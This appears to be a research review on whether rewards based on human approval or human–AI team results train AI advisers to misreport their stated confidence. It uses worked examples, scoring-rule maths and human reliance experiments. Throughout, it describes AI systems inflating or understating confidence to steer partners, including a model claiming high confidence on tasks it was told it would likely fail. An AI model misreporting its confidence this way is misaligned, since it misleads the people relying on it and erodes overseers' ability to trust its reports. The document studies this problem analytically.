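# Do rewards from human teammates teach AI systems to misreport their confidence?

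## The question, and what is needed to follow it

Many AI systems offer advice, such as a diagnosis, a forecast or a piece of code, and a person decides whether to use it. The system also gives a report, which here means anything it tells the person about its confidence or the state of the world. Developers can train such a system on how well it and the person perform together, or on how the person responds. The reward then depends partly on how the person reacts to the report, so a false report may receive a higher reward than a true one.

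Take an adviser that is 70% sure of its answer, and suppose that answers of this kind do turn out right seven times in ten. Its partner ignores anything stated below 80% and falls back on unaided judgement, which is right six times in ten. If the adviser reports 70%, the pair is right 60% of the time. If it reports 80%, the partner follows the advice and the pair is right 70% of the time. The false report produces the better result, and training on results runs as follows:

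1. The adviser gives an answer and a report of its confidence.
2. The partner reads the report and follows the advice or doesn't.
3. The pair's final decision turns out right or wrong.
4. The training program converts that result into a number, the reward.
5. An update changes the adviser's policy (its rule for what to output in each situation) so that outputs which earned more than average become more likely.

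An adviser's outputs vary from one attempt to the next, so on questions like this one it will sometimes report 70% and sometimes 80%. Over many rounds, the 80% reports are rewarded seven times in ten and the 70% reports six times in ten. That difference is enough for the training update to make 80% reports more likely. Nobody has told the system to exaggerate, and it doesn't need a model of its partner to learn to do so.

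Real people resemble this partner to some degree. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) had participants answer questions, such as which period a painting came from, then showed them advice with a confidence attached and let them revise. People changed their response only about half the time. The researchers fitted a model of this behaviour and used it to search for the way of restating the confidence that would make people's final answers best, without changing the recommended answer. The resulting confidence was inflated. Among British participants on two of the tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the inflated confidence than with the original. This is a small, simple version of the loop, because the advice was only the averaged answers of earlier participants and the search adjusted just two numbers.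 The researchers concede that their method can mislead the user.

### Calibration, and two ways to score it

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence should be true. Calibration is separate from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Conversely, a model that is right 95% of the time is badly calibrated if it always states 60% confidence.

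Ten forecasts are enough to show how the usual measures work.

| Forecast | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |

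To compute expected calibration error (ECE), we group the forecasts by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The forecasts at 0.9 were right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.1. Those at 0.6 were right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.2. Each group holds half the forecasts, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The last column sums to 2.25 over ten answers, so the score is 0.225.

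One measure can improve while the other gets worse. If the forecaster had said 0.6 all ten times, the ECE would drop to zero, because six of the ten were right. But the Brier score would worsen to 0.24, because the reports would no longer separate the predictions more likely to be right from those less likely. Had it said 0.8 for the first five and 0.4 for the rest, the ECE would again be zero and the Brier score would fall to 0.20. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push ECE toward zero just by stating its overall accuracy every time. ECE also depends on how the predictions are grouped.

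The Brier score resists this trick because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning a way of scoring probabilities under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the stated confidence is $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest at $q = p$. The adviser in the opening case would expect a score of 0.21 for reporting its true 70% and 0.22 for reporting 80%.

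Some penalties that look sensible lack this property. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests correcting the inflated confidence that comes from training on human feedback with a penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, without squaring it. An adviser with a 70% chance of being right would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the penalty would encourage overconfidence.

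### Miscalibration is not lying

A miscalibrated report may be sincere. If an adviser estimates that it is right 80% of the time, and says so, but the true figure is 70%, it is miscalibrated even though its report matches its estimate. Misreporting is a gap between the adviser's estimate and its report. Lying also involves an intention to deceive, which the training loop doesn't require. In the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, adjusting two numbers turned modest confidence into high confidence, and those numbers can't have intentions.

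A forecaster can misreport its confidence and still be well calibrated. If the forecaster in the table could tell its strong forecasts from its weak ones but still said 0.6 every time, it would be perfectly calibrated. But it would not be telling its partner which forecasts were strong, which is what the partner most needed to know.

A language model's estimate and its report can differ. The model assigns probabilities to the words it produces, and it can also use those words to state a confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that either signal can be well calibrated while the other is not. The partner normally sees only the text, not the probabilities.

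*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) isolated misreporting by telling a language model its true chance of success on each task. The model played an agent that collects a fee whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, which can't be explained by ignorance of its chances. This shows a model responding to an incentive described in its prompt. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show whether rewards would teach a model the same habit.

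### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from being shown the correct output. A reward function gives each attempt a number, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for language models, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. Only reward differences within the group matter, so if every response gets the same reward, the update favours none of them.

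Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give responses that people prefer, or that a second model predicts they would prefer. Raters typically see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. This lets developers train for qualities that have no answer key, such as tact or clarity. It also means that training rewards answers that seem right to raters, who often have no way to check whether those answers are true.

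Training generates too many responses for people to rate, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and use its scores as the reward. In the standard formulation, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Developers fit the scores to real choices, so the scores reflect the raters' preferences. If raters tend to prefer the more assured of two equally good answers, the reward model will give assured answers higher scores, and training will then reward assurance even when the answer is wrong.

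Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard version, in which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A lucky guess therefore earns the same reward as a well-founded answer, while "I don't know" earns nothing, just like a mistake.

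### Three rewards that treat confidence differently

An indifferent reward, such as the one in standard RLVR, does not change with the confidence the AI states. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) define a miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating confidence $c$ when its true chance of being right is $p$. Under a reward built on the Brier score, the penalty is $(c-p)^2$. Under a reward for correctness alone, the model's expected reward is $p$ whatever confidence it states, so the penalty is zero for both overclaiming and underclaiming.

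This is compatible with the statement by Damani and colleagues that such rewards encourage overconfident guessing. The reward favours a guess over an abstention, but it does not depend on the confidence reported with the guess. Training can still change the reported confidence, because the same network produces both it and the answer, and changes to one affect the other. Calibration drifts as a result, and Damani and colleagues measured it getting worse on unfamiliar tasks.

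An approval reward is based on human ratings, acceptance or other reactions, whether or not the result was good. RLHF usually uses one, and the fee in the game that Arghal and colleagues designed is another. Such a reward may encourage an AI system to sound sure, but the size and even the direction of this effect depend on the audience. Raters who disliked bluster, for example, would reward hedging.

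A team reward depends on the result the human and the AI reach together. For example, the adviser in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) is trained to improve the pair's performance, and it uses a model of when its partner accepts advice to learn when to speak and what to recommend. Such a reward may encourage steering, which means choosing a report for its effect on the partner's decision rather than for its accuracy. Inflating confidence raises the reward when the partner tends to reject good advice (under-reliance), as in the opening case, and understating it can raise the reward when the partner tends to follow bad advice (over-reliance). Vodrahalli and colleagues constructed theoretical examples of both.

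The human partner may also change. *Learning to Trust* (2026) examines whether people can learn from experience to correct for an AI whose confidence runs too high or too low. If they can, a stated confidence of 80% that once persuaded the partner no longer does, and the policy the AI learned in training no longer matches the partner's threshold.

### What would count as evidence of selection

A trained model that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time could have been trained with any of the three rewards. Its overconfidence may have earned reward. It might equally have been there from the start, or have arisen by drift during training, if the reward did nothing to correct it.

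Counting how often a habit appears before and after training doesn't settle this, for a reason that Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put in one line of algebra. Let $s$ measure how much of some trait an output has, say whether it claims 80% or more, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. For a trait that one can read off the output itself, the change in its average level is

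$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it directly. If confident wording tends to accompany correct answers, rewarding correctness can also make confident wording more common.

Soubki and colleagues' experiment shows better than the equation what a convincing test looks like. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included somebody's suggested answer, and they rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right half the time or more, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, wrong suggestions had almost no effect. (With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time carries no information.) Soubki and colleagues call the habit a hitchhiker because the reward rule did not refer to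 it. The name seems slightly misleading, since following a suggestion that beats chance does earn reward on average. But the design is sound, because they varied the accuracy of the suggestions, kept the model, the underlying problems and the reward rule fixed, and checked whether the habit appeared.

The equivalent test for confidence would train copies of one model on the same questions and vary only the partner. Suppose one partner ignores answers given with less than 80% confidence and another ignores those below 90%. If the reward selects for misreporting, stated confidence should cluster just above 80% in one copy and just above 90% in the other. A copy whose partner follows advice too readily should learn to understate its confidence, which a general drift towards overconfidence could not explain. Another copy, rewarded only for correct answers, would show how far stated confidence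 moves when the reward does not depend on it. If all the copies drift alike, the training merely failed to select against miscalibration. Work on measuring such pressures directly is very recent. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December, introduces a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common.

It would also help to know whether training changed the model's own estimate of its accuracy. Arghal and colleagues asked their model for its confidence on mathematics questions twice, once plainly and once inside the game. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked plainly and by about 19 in the game, so roughly half of the in-game error was there before any incentive. The same comparison would work on a trained adviser. If it still gives 70% when asked outside the partnership but 80% within it, training has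 taught it to misreport to its partner. If it gives 80% both times, it may have become worse at estimating how often it is right.

The distinction also affects the remedy. If the existing reward is the same whether or not the AI reports its confidence accurately, no incentive opposes a small added reward for calibration, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) rightly describes such a reward as an incentive and not a guarantee. If approval or the team's result already rewards a false report, the added reward for a true one has to be large enough to outweigh that incentive.

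## How people respond to an AI's stated confidence

In the opening case, the adviser gained by claiming 80% because its partner ignored anything lower. If people gave each report the weight it deserved, a false report could only lead them to worse decisions, and a team reward would favour accuracy. Whether such a reward favours misreporting, and in which direction, therefore depends on how people read stated confidence. Most experiments on this use an AI whose behaviour stays fixed, so they show how people react before an AI has been trained to exploit those reactions.

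### Ten points too high or too low

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of participants, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Participants never learned whether any answer was right.

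The researchers ran a second experiment with 126 new participants. This time, they told people whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident, and showed them the right answers during ten practice questions. Participants again got no feedback on the 30 main questions.

| Average stated confidence | Help given | Recognised the miscalibration | Adoption of advice | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
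|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 29% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | no | – | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | no | 26% | 70% | 7.2 |
| 60% | yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% | yes | – | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% | yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

Without help, people mostly trusted the AI's stated confidence. Adoption was 29 percentage points higher for the most confident version of the AI than for the least confident, although both were equally accurate. Only about a quarter of the people who used a miscalibrated AI noticed anything wrong.

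Yet the calibrated version produced the best results. People working alone got 65% of the photographs right, not far below the AI's 70%, so when they deferred too often they gave up correct answers of their own. They followed more wrong advice when the AI's confidence was inflated and rejected more right advice when it was understated. A team reward would therefore have favoured the calibrated reports. Inflated confidence improved the team's results in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, where people made too little use of good advice. So even when people take an AI's confidence at face value, a team reward does not necessarily give the AI an incentive to inflate it.

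Other rewards would have ranked the three versions differently. An approval reward that counted accepted advice would have scored the 80% version highest. A reward for the AI's own correct answers would have scored all three the same, since they were equally accurate.

The help barely improved results. Most people now knew that their AI was miscalibrated, but those with the overconfident version went from adopting its advice too often to adopting it less often than the calibrated group did. They had lost trust in its answers as well as in its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. The wording of the warning may have contributed, since its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

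### What else a confident report changes

A confident report can also make people surer of themselves. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had people answer yes-or-no reasoning questions and estimate their chance of being right. Some then saw a language model's answer, others saw the answer with the model's confidence, and all could revise their responses. Seeing the answer raised accuracy by roughly six or seven percentage points, and adding the confidence brought no significant further gain. But overconfidence, the gap between how often people thought they were right and how often they were, grew by 7.6 points among those who saw the model's confidence, compared with 4.2 points among those who saw only the answer.

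A team reward that counts only right answers would miss this harm, because the person's final answer is right about as often either way. But someone who relies on that answer to invest money or choose a treatment may take too much risk. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a smaller effect in the same direction. Participants who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty rated their confidence in their own decisions at 5.87 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low.

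An AI's stated confidence influences some people more than others. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the changes came almost entirely from people who had been unsure of their own answer. Those with above-median confidence gained neither accuracy nor overconfidence. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to improve reliance by correcting people's confidence in their own judgement instead of the AI's. This made people less likely to reject correct advice about strangers' incomes, but no less likely to follow wrong advice. The same stated confidence of 80% may therefore fail to persuade one person but mislead another.

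An AI can also convey confidence through its wording and the length of its explanations. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied too heavily on strongly worded answers in every language tested, though by differing amounts. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI that reports a well-calibrated 70% could therefore still persuade people as if it had claimed more, through assured wording or a longer explanation.

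Even an honest display of doubt can increase people's agreement with an AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people agreed with a language model more often when its uncertainty was marked on individual tokens (words or parts of words). A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Developers who check only whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy would miss these effects.

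### When people ignore or resist confidence

Experienced users may pay little attention to an AI's stated confidence when they have other evidence. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. On some questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates before making a final decision. On these questions, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%.

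Teams kept a wrong answer 3.9% of the time when an AI's output contained the right one, and abandoned a right answer 1.7% of the time when at least one AI was wrong. These averages make the teams' judgment look better than it was. In 820 of the 998 cases behind the 3.9% figure, the players were unsure of their answer and had little reason to keep it. When they were confident and wrong, they kept their answer 17% of the time. If one AI backed the wrong answer while the other had the right one, they kept it 65% of the time, although this happened in only 31 cases. The 3.9% figure also leaves out teams that swapped one wrong answer for another.

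Players rarely revised their answers because of an AI's stated confidence. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted the players' reasons for each revision. Confidence scores accounted for about 2% of revisions, and the resulting answers were right only about half the time. Players mostly relied on whether the two AIs agreed or on their own knowledge. This was reasonable, because different people had built the agents, and 93% confidence from one didn't mean the same as 93% from another. An AI would gain almost no reward by misreporting its confidence to players like these.

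Whether an explanation contained quotation marks predicted which answer players would choose with 70% accuracy, but only weakly predicted which answer was right. These correlations come from a tournament in which the explanations were not varied at random, but they suggest what an AI might learn to produce if it were rewarded based on players' choices.

People can also resist an AI's confident judgments. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people written accounts of events such as car accidents, each with a verdict from a fictitious lie detector. Verdicts and participants' answers both used a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true). When the detector called an account a lie, people's answers averaged 19 points closer to the truthful end than its verdict. When it called an account true, their answers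 averaged only 5 points closer to the lie end. The gap between people's answers and the detector's accusations widened as its confidence rose.

Some of that widening is arithmetic, because a participant who left every answer at zero would be 5 points from a weak verdict of −5 and 45 points from a strong one of −45. But the same arithmetic applies to verdicts of truthfulness, where the gap didn't vary significantly with confidence. So people seem to have resisted confident accusations in particular. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default, dislike accusing others and overrate their own ability to spot lies.

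People judged less accurately because they resisted the detector's accusations. Given one true account and one lie picked at random, the more accurate detector would rate the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, compared with 76% for the people it advised. If milder accusations persuaded people more, a team reward would favour understating confidence. The experiment shows that people discount strong accusations, but not whether milder ones persuade them more, because the researchers measured how far people's judgments were from the verdict. A strong verdict can leave a wide gap while still pulling people further towards "lie" than a weak one.

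### Learning how to read an AI

These reactions might fade as people gain experience with an AI. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers had 200 participants each complete 50 rounds of a task. In each round, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw an AI's claim about which colour was most common and its confidence in that claim, and judged whether the claim was right. They immediately learned whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent if they had. The colours were equally common, so the dots didn't help. The AI was right half the time, and participants could do better than chance only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy.

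For one group, right answers tended to come with confidence above 50% and wrong ones with confidence below it. The researchers raised all the confidence scores for another group and lowered them for a third. With the overconfident AI, the best rule was to accept only answers with confidence above 75%. For the last group, they reversed the relationship, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

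People adjusted quickly to the shifts. With the overconfident AI, they judged 55% of claims correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. With the underconfident AI, accuracy rose from 62% to 88%, much like in the group with the unshifted signal. The reversed signal was harder to adjust to, and accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a two-parameter model. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $v$ is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

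$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust, which sets how the person reads a stated 50%, and $w$ is sensitivity, which sets how strongly the person's estimate responds to changes in stated confidence. With $b=0$ and $w=1$, the person takes every number at face value. The estimated averages at the start were $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$, so a typical participant read 50% as about 65%, and 90% as about 89%. These participants read strong claims about right but overrated modest ones, unlike the partner in the opening case, who dismissed modest claims.

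After each round, the model compares the estimate with what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It moves $b$ by a fraction of the difference, and $w$ by a fraction of the difference multiplied by $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is zero at 50% and moves further from zero as confidence gets more extreme. A mistake at 50% therefore lowers only baseline trust, while a mistake at 90% also makes the person less inclined to treat high confidence as a good sign.

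With the overconfident AI, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose to nearly 3. These figures imply that participants took a stated 60% to mean a chance of about 70% at the start and about 32% at the end. They had learned to distrust the AI's claims of moderate confidence and to pay closer attention to differences in its confidence. In contrast, when Li and colleagues warned participants that their AI was overconfident, the participants mostly just followed it less.

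When the AI's confidence signal was reversed, 44% of participants never learned to do much better than chance, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These participants' sensitivity to the AI's confidence ended near zero, so they had stopped using it.

### When a bias lasts

The dot task made learning unusually easy. Feedback was immediate, participants had no opinion to defend, and the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have correctly judged 97% of claims.

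Without feedback, people may learn almost nothing from an assistant's record of right and wrong answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied this record rather than the assistant's stated confidence. In the largest of their four experiments, 420 students answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability. About half of them then discussed five questions with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. The model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for a wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly and with great confidence.

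Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Among them, the model persuaded 67% of those it had previously advised well and 21% of those it had advised badly. Among students who got no feedback, it persuaded 38% of those it had advised well and 48% of those it had given four wrong answers in a row, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the consistently wrong assistant as less accurate than the helpful one, yet they followed its final advice just as often.

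Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, which compared language models with human advisers, the models persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with them in the first conversation, while the humans persuaded 50%. Experience mainly gave people reasons to trust a model less, and those reasons came only from feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people tend to consult language models about things they don't know, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice. Across the four experiments, people who were 90% sure of their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to be persuaded by a true claim than by a false one. For those who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point.

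The number of rounds also matters, because moderate miscalibration is hard to detect in a short record. An adviser that claims 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time will get about seven out of ten answers right. But an adviser that really is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer right in about a third of such sets. Even someone who kept a perfect tally couldn't reliably tell the two apart after ten rounds, so the ten practice questions that Li and colleagues provided were too few for people to work out the size of the gap themselves. The trivia players had longer and could watch their scores. When their two AIs disagreed, they picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later.

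What people learn about an AI's stated confidence also goes out of date if the AI changes. The students who had received four right answers, with feedback, were the most easily misled by the fifth. Likewise, someone who has learned to read a stated 60% as 32% will underrate a calibrated successor and reject advice they should follow. Until that person relearns, a team reward would favour inflated reports over honest ones. None of these experiments changed how an AI reported its confidence partway through, so they don't show how long relearning takes. An AI still in training might change its reports again before the person had caught up.

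## Why a reward for team results can favour false confidence

Whether a false report improves the pair's results depends on how readily the person follows advice and how well that person would do alone. A simple model makes this exact. The adviser has a true chance $p$ of being right and states a confidence $q$. Its partner follows the advice if $q$ is at least some threshold $t$. Otherwise the partner decides alone and is right with probability $h$. The pair's chance of being right is then

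$$\begin{cases} p & \text{if } q \ge t \\ h & \text{if } q < t. \end{cases}$$

### When the truth earns less

In the opening case, $h = 0.6$, $t = 0.8$ and $p = 0.7$, so a claim of 80% raises the pair's accuracy from 60% to 70%. Now suppose that an equally able partner follows any advice given with a stated confidence of 50% or more, and that the adviser's true chance of being right is 55%. If the adviser reports 55%, the partner follows the advice and the pair is right 55% of the time. If the adviser claims 45%, the partner decides alone and is right 60% of the time, so a reward for team results favours understatement in this case.

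The pair does best if the partner follows the advice whenever $p$ is above $h$. With honest reports, the partner follows it whenever $p$ is at least $t$. These two rules give equally good results for every $p$ only if $t = h$. If $t > h$, exaggerating confidence gains $p - h$ whenever $p$ lies between $h$ and $t$. If $t < h$, understating confidence gains $h - p$ whenever $p$ lies between $t$ and $h$.

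Suppose $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50% and 100%. With the partner from the opening example, the pair is right 72% of the time if the adviser reports honestly, 76% if it gives the best possible reports, and 75% if it always claims 100% confidence. Always claiming certainty therefore beats honesty here, and a system could learn to do it without being able to tell its strong answers from its weak ones. If the partner's threshold improved to $t = 0.7$, the advantage of the best reports over honest ones would shrink from four percentage points to one.

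The reward is flat on each side of the threshold. If $p$ is 0.9, claims of 80%, 90% and 100% all produce the same result and so earn the same reward. An adviser whose reports vary only between 65% and 75% never reaches the threshold, so it never learns that reporting 80% would earn more. Once nearly all of an adviser's reports clear 80%, the reward does not keep them near 80%, so they may drift up to 100%.

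A person can have good reason to use a threshold that differs from $h$. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or solves the task unaided, and it counts the effort of checking as well as the quality of the decision. Someone who would give up ten points of accuracy to avoid the work is right to accept advice at 50% confidence, even if they would be right 60% of the time alone. A reward that counts only right answers would penalise this choice as if it were a bias, and would favour reports that understate the AI's confidence so that the person does the work.

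Real partners rarely switch at one sharp point. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) cites growing evidence that people follow AI advice only some of the time, depending on how much they trust the AI and what they have seen it do. Let $s(q)$ be the chance that the partner follows advice stated with confidence $q$. The pair is then right with probability

$$h + (p-h)\,s(q).$$

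If a partner is always more likely to follow advice given with higher confidence, the adviser's best report is 100% whenever $p$ is above $h$, and as low as possible whenever $p$ is below it. For example, an adviser that is 61% sure, working with a partner who is right 60% of the time, gains slightly by claiming certainty. Because any change in reported confidence changes the expected reward, the reward favours exaggeration even where an honest report would usually have persuaded the partner.

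The formula also suggests why inflating every confidence report can backfire, as it did when Li and colleagues asked people to identify cities from photographs. Inflation makes people follow the AI more often, both on questions where it is more likely than they are to be right and on questions where it is less likely.

### Other readers, and readers who learn

A confidence report fitted to one person can mislead another. Suppose the adviser has learned to claim 80% when its true chance of being right is 70%. It now works with someone who is right 75% of the time alone and follows only advice stated at 75% or more, which is the ideal threshold for them. An honest report would leave this person to decide alone, but after the inflated report they follow the advice and are right only 70% of the time. If half of the adviser's partners are like this person and half are like the partner in the opening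 case, inflation lowers accuracy by five percentage points in the first group and raises it by ten in the second, so a reward averaged over both groups still favours inflation.

The partner may also learn what the adviser's reports mean, as people did with feedback in *Learning to Trust*. Suppose the threshold in the opening case was too high only because the partner discounted stated confidence. Once they know that 80% from this adviser means 70%, they will follow it, because 70% is better than they can do alone. But they would also follow an honest 70% if they knew it was honest. An adviser that adds ten points and a partner who subtracts ten make the same decisions as an honest adviser and a trusting partner, at least until the inflated reports bunch up at 100% and the partner can no longer tell them apart. Learning therefore removes the reason to exaggerate further, but the team reward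 doesn't train the adviser to report honestly again.

Alternatively, the partner might insist on 80% confidence because they wrongly believe they are right 80% of the time when working alone. Learning what the reports mean doesn't correct that belief, so if this partner discovers that claims made with 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, they will stop following them.

The adviser can still steer this partner without being miscalibrated. Suppose again that $p$ is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and that the adviser says "80%" whenever $p$ is above 60%. The true chances in those cases average 80%, so the claims come true exactly as often as stated. Even a partner who keeps perfect records has no reason to stop following them, and the pair reaches the best possible result of 76%. A more demanding partner could limit this steering. If they required 85%, the adviser could group together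 only the cases above 70%. A test of calibration wouldn't detect the steering with either partner.

### The experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues

The experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues was an early test of these ideas with real people. In four tasks of 32 questions each, participants decided which of two periods a painting came from, which of two American cities a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether a person described in census data had a high income. They answered by moving a pointer along a scale with one answer at each end and "unsure" in the middle, then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. They earned more for being confidently right and less for being confidently wrong.

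The advice was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074, and more accurate than the people who received it.

| Task | People alone | People after advice | Advice alone | Responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% | 52% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% | 56% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% | 35% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% | 48% |

From these data, the researchers built a two-stage model of the human partner. An activation model predicts whether a person will change their response, and an integration model predicts how far the response will move if it changes. Each is a small neural network that takes in the person's first response, the advice, and background details such as age and education. The integration model explained 73% of the variation in how far responses moved among people who were not in its training data. The activation model predicted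 a change most often when the advice was confident and wrong. This is less alarming given that most first answers were right, so wrong advice usually contradicted them. Lowering one's confidence also counted as a change.

The researchers then used this model to search for the best values of two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which set how confident the advice appears. If $c$ is the original confidence in the recommended answer, the restated confidence $c'$ satisfies

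$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \alpha\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ leaves the confidence unchanged. A larger $\alpha$ stretches differences in confidence, while $\beta$ sets a minimum. For example, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$ raise 50% to 73%. The best $\beta$ was large, so even advice little better than a coin toss appeared with considerable confidence.

This equation has the same form as the one *Learning to Trust* uses to describe how people read confidence, so an AI could in principle use it to cancel a reader's distortion. Typical participants overrated modest claims at the start of that experiment, so the AI would have to state a true 70% as about 59% for them. The inflated setting that suited one group would have made another group's misreading worse.

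The search scored the person's final response as a probability rather than just counting right answers. It used a proper scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes, which limits exaggeration. Suppose the partner in the opening case either adopts the adviser's stated confidence or decides alone with 60% confidence. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 if the partner decides alone, 0.22 if the adviser claims 80%, and 0.25 if it claims 90%. Claiming 80% therefore still improves the expected score, but if the partner would accept nothing below 90%, the adviser would do better to let them decide alone. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' theoretical examples, the best report is likewise the smallest change that makes the person follow the advice, if following it improves the score.

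The model of the human partner predicted that the restated confidence would raise final accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. The predicted gain rose to 3.1 points when the researchers made the simulated advice more accurate and fell to 0.7 when they made it less accurate. They then recruited 50 new American participants for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the restated confidence. Accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. With British participants, the gain was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities, or 5.2 overall. Across both countries combined, the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, and the rise in people's confidence in correct answers was much clearer.

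Among the Americans, the gains were larger for paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate, as the formula for a gradual response predicts. If people follow the advice ten percentage points more often, they should gain about 2.6 points of accuracy on paintings, where the advice was 26 points more accurate than they were, but only 0.8 on the census task. The British results match the formula less closely. The restated confidence made people change their responses more often on cities than on paintings, yet accuracy rose five times as much on paintings. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because each task had only 50 people, split between two versions of the advice.

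In a further test on paintings, the researchers showed one group every recommendation with the same confidence, near the "certain" end of the scale, so the confidence carried no information. After adjusting for differences in people's first responses, accuracy rose by 29.1 points in this group, 28.5 with the restated confidence and 19.0 with the original. Each group had only about 25 people, but the result suggests that much of the benefit came from people following good advice more often, rather than from judging better when to follow it. A reward based on these results would have given the AI little incentive to express different levels of confidence in its strong and weak answers.

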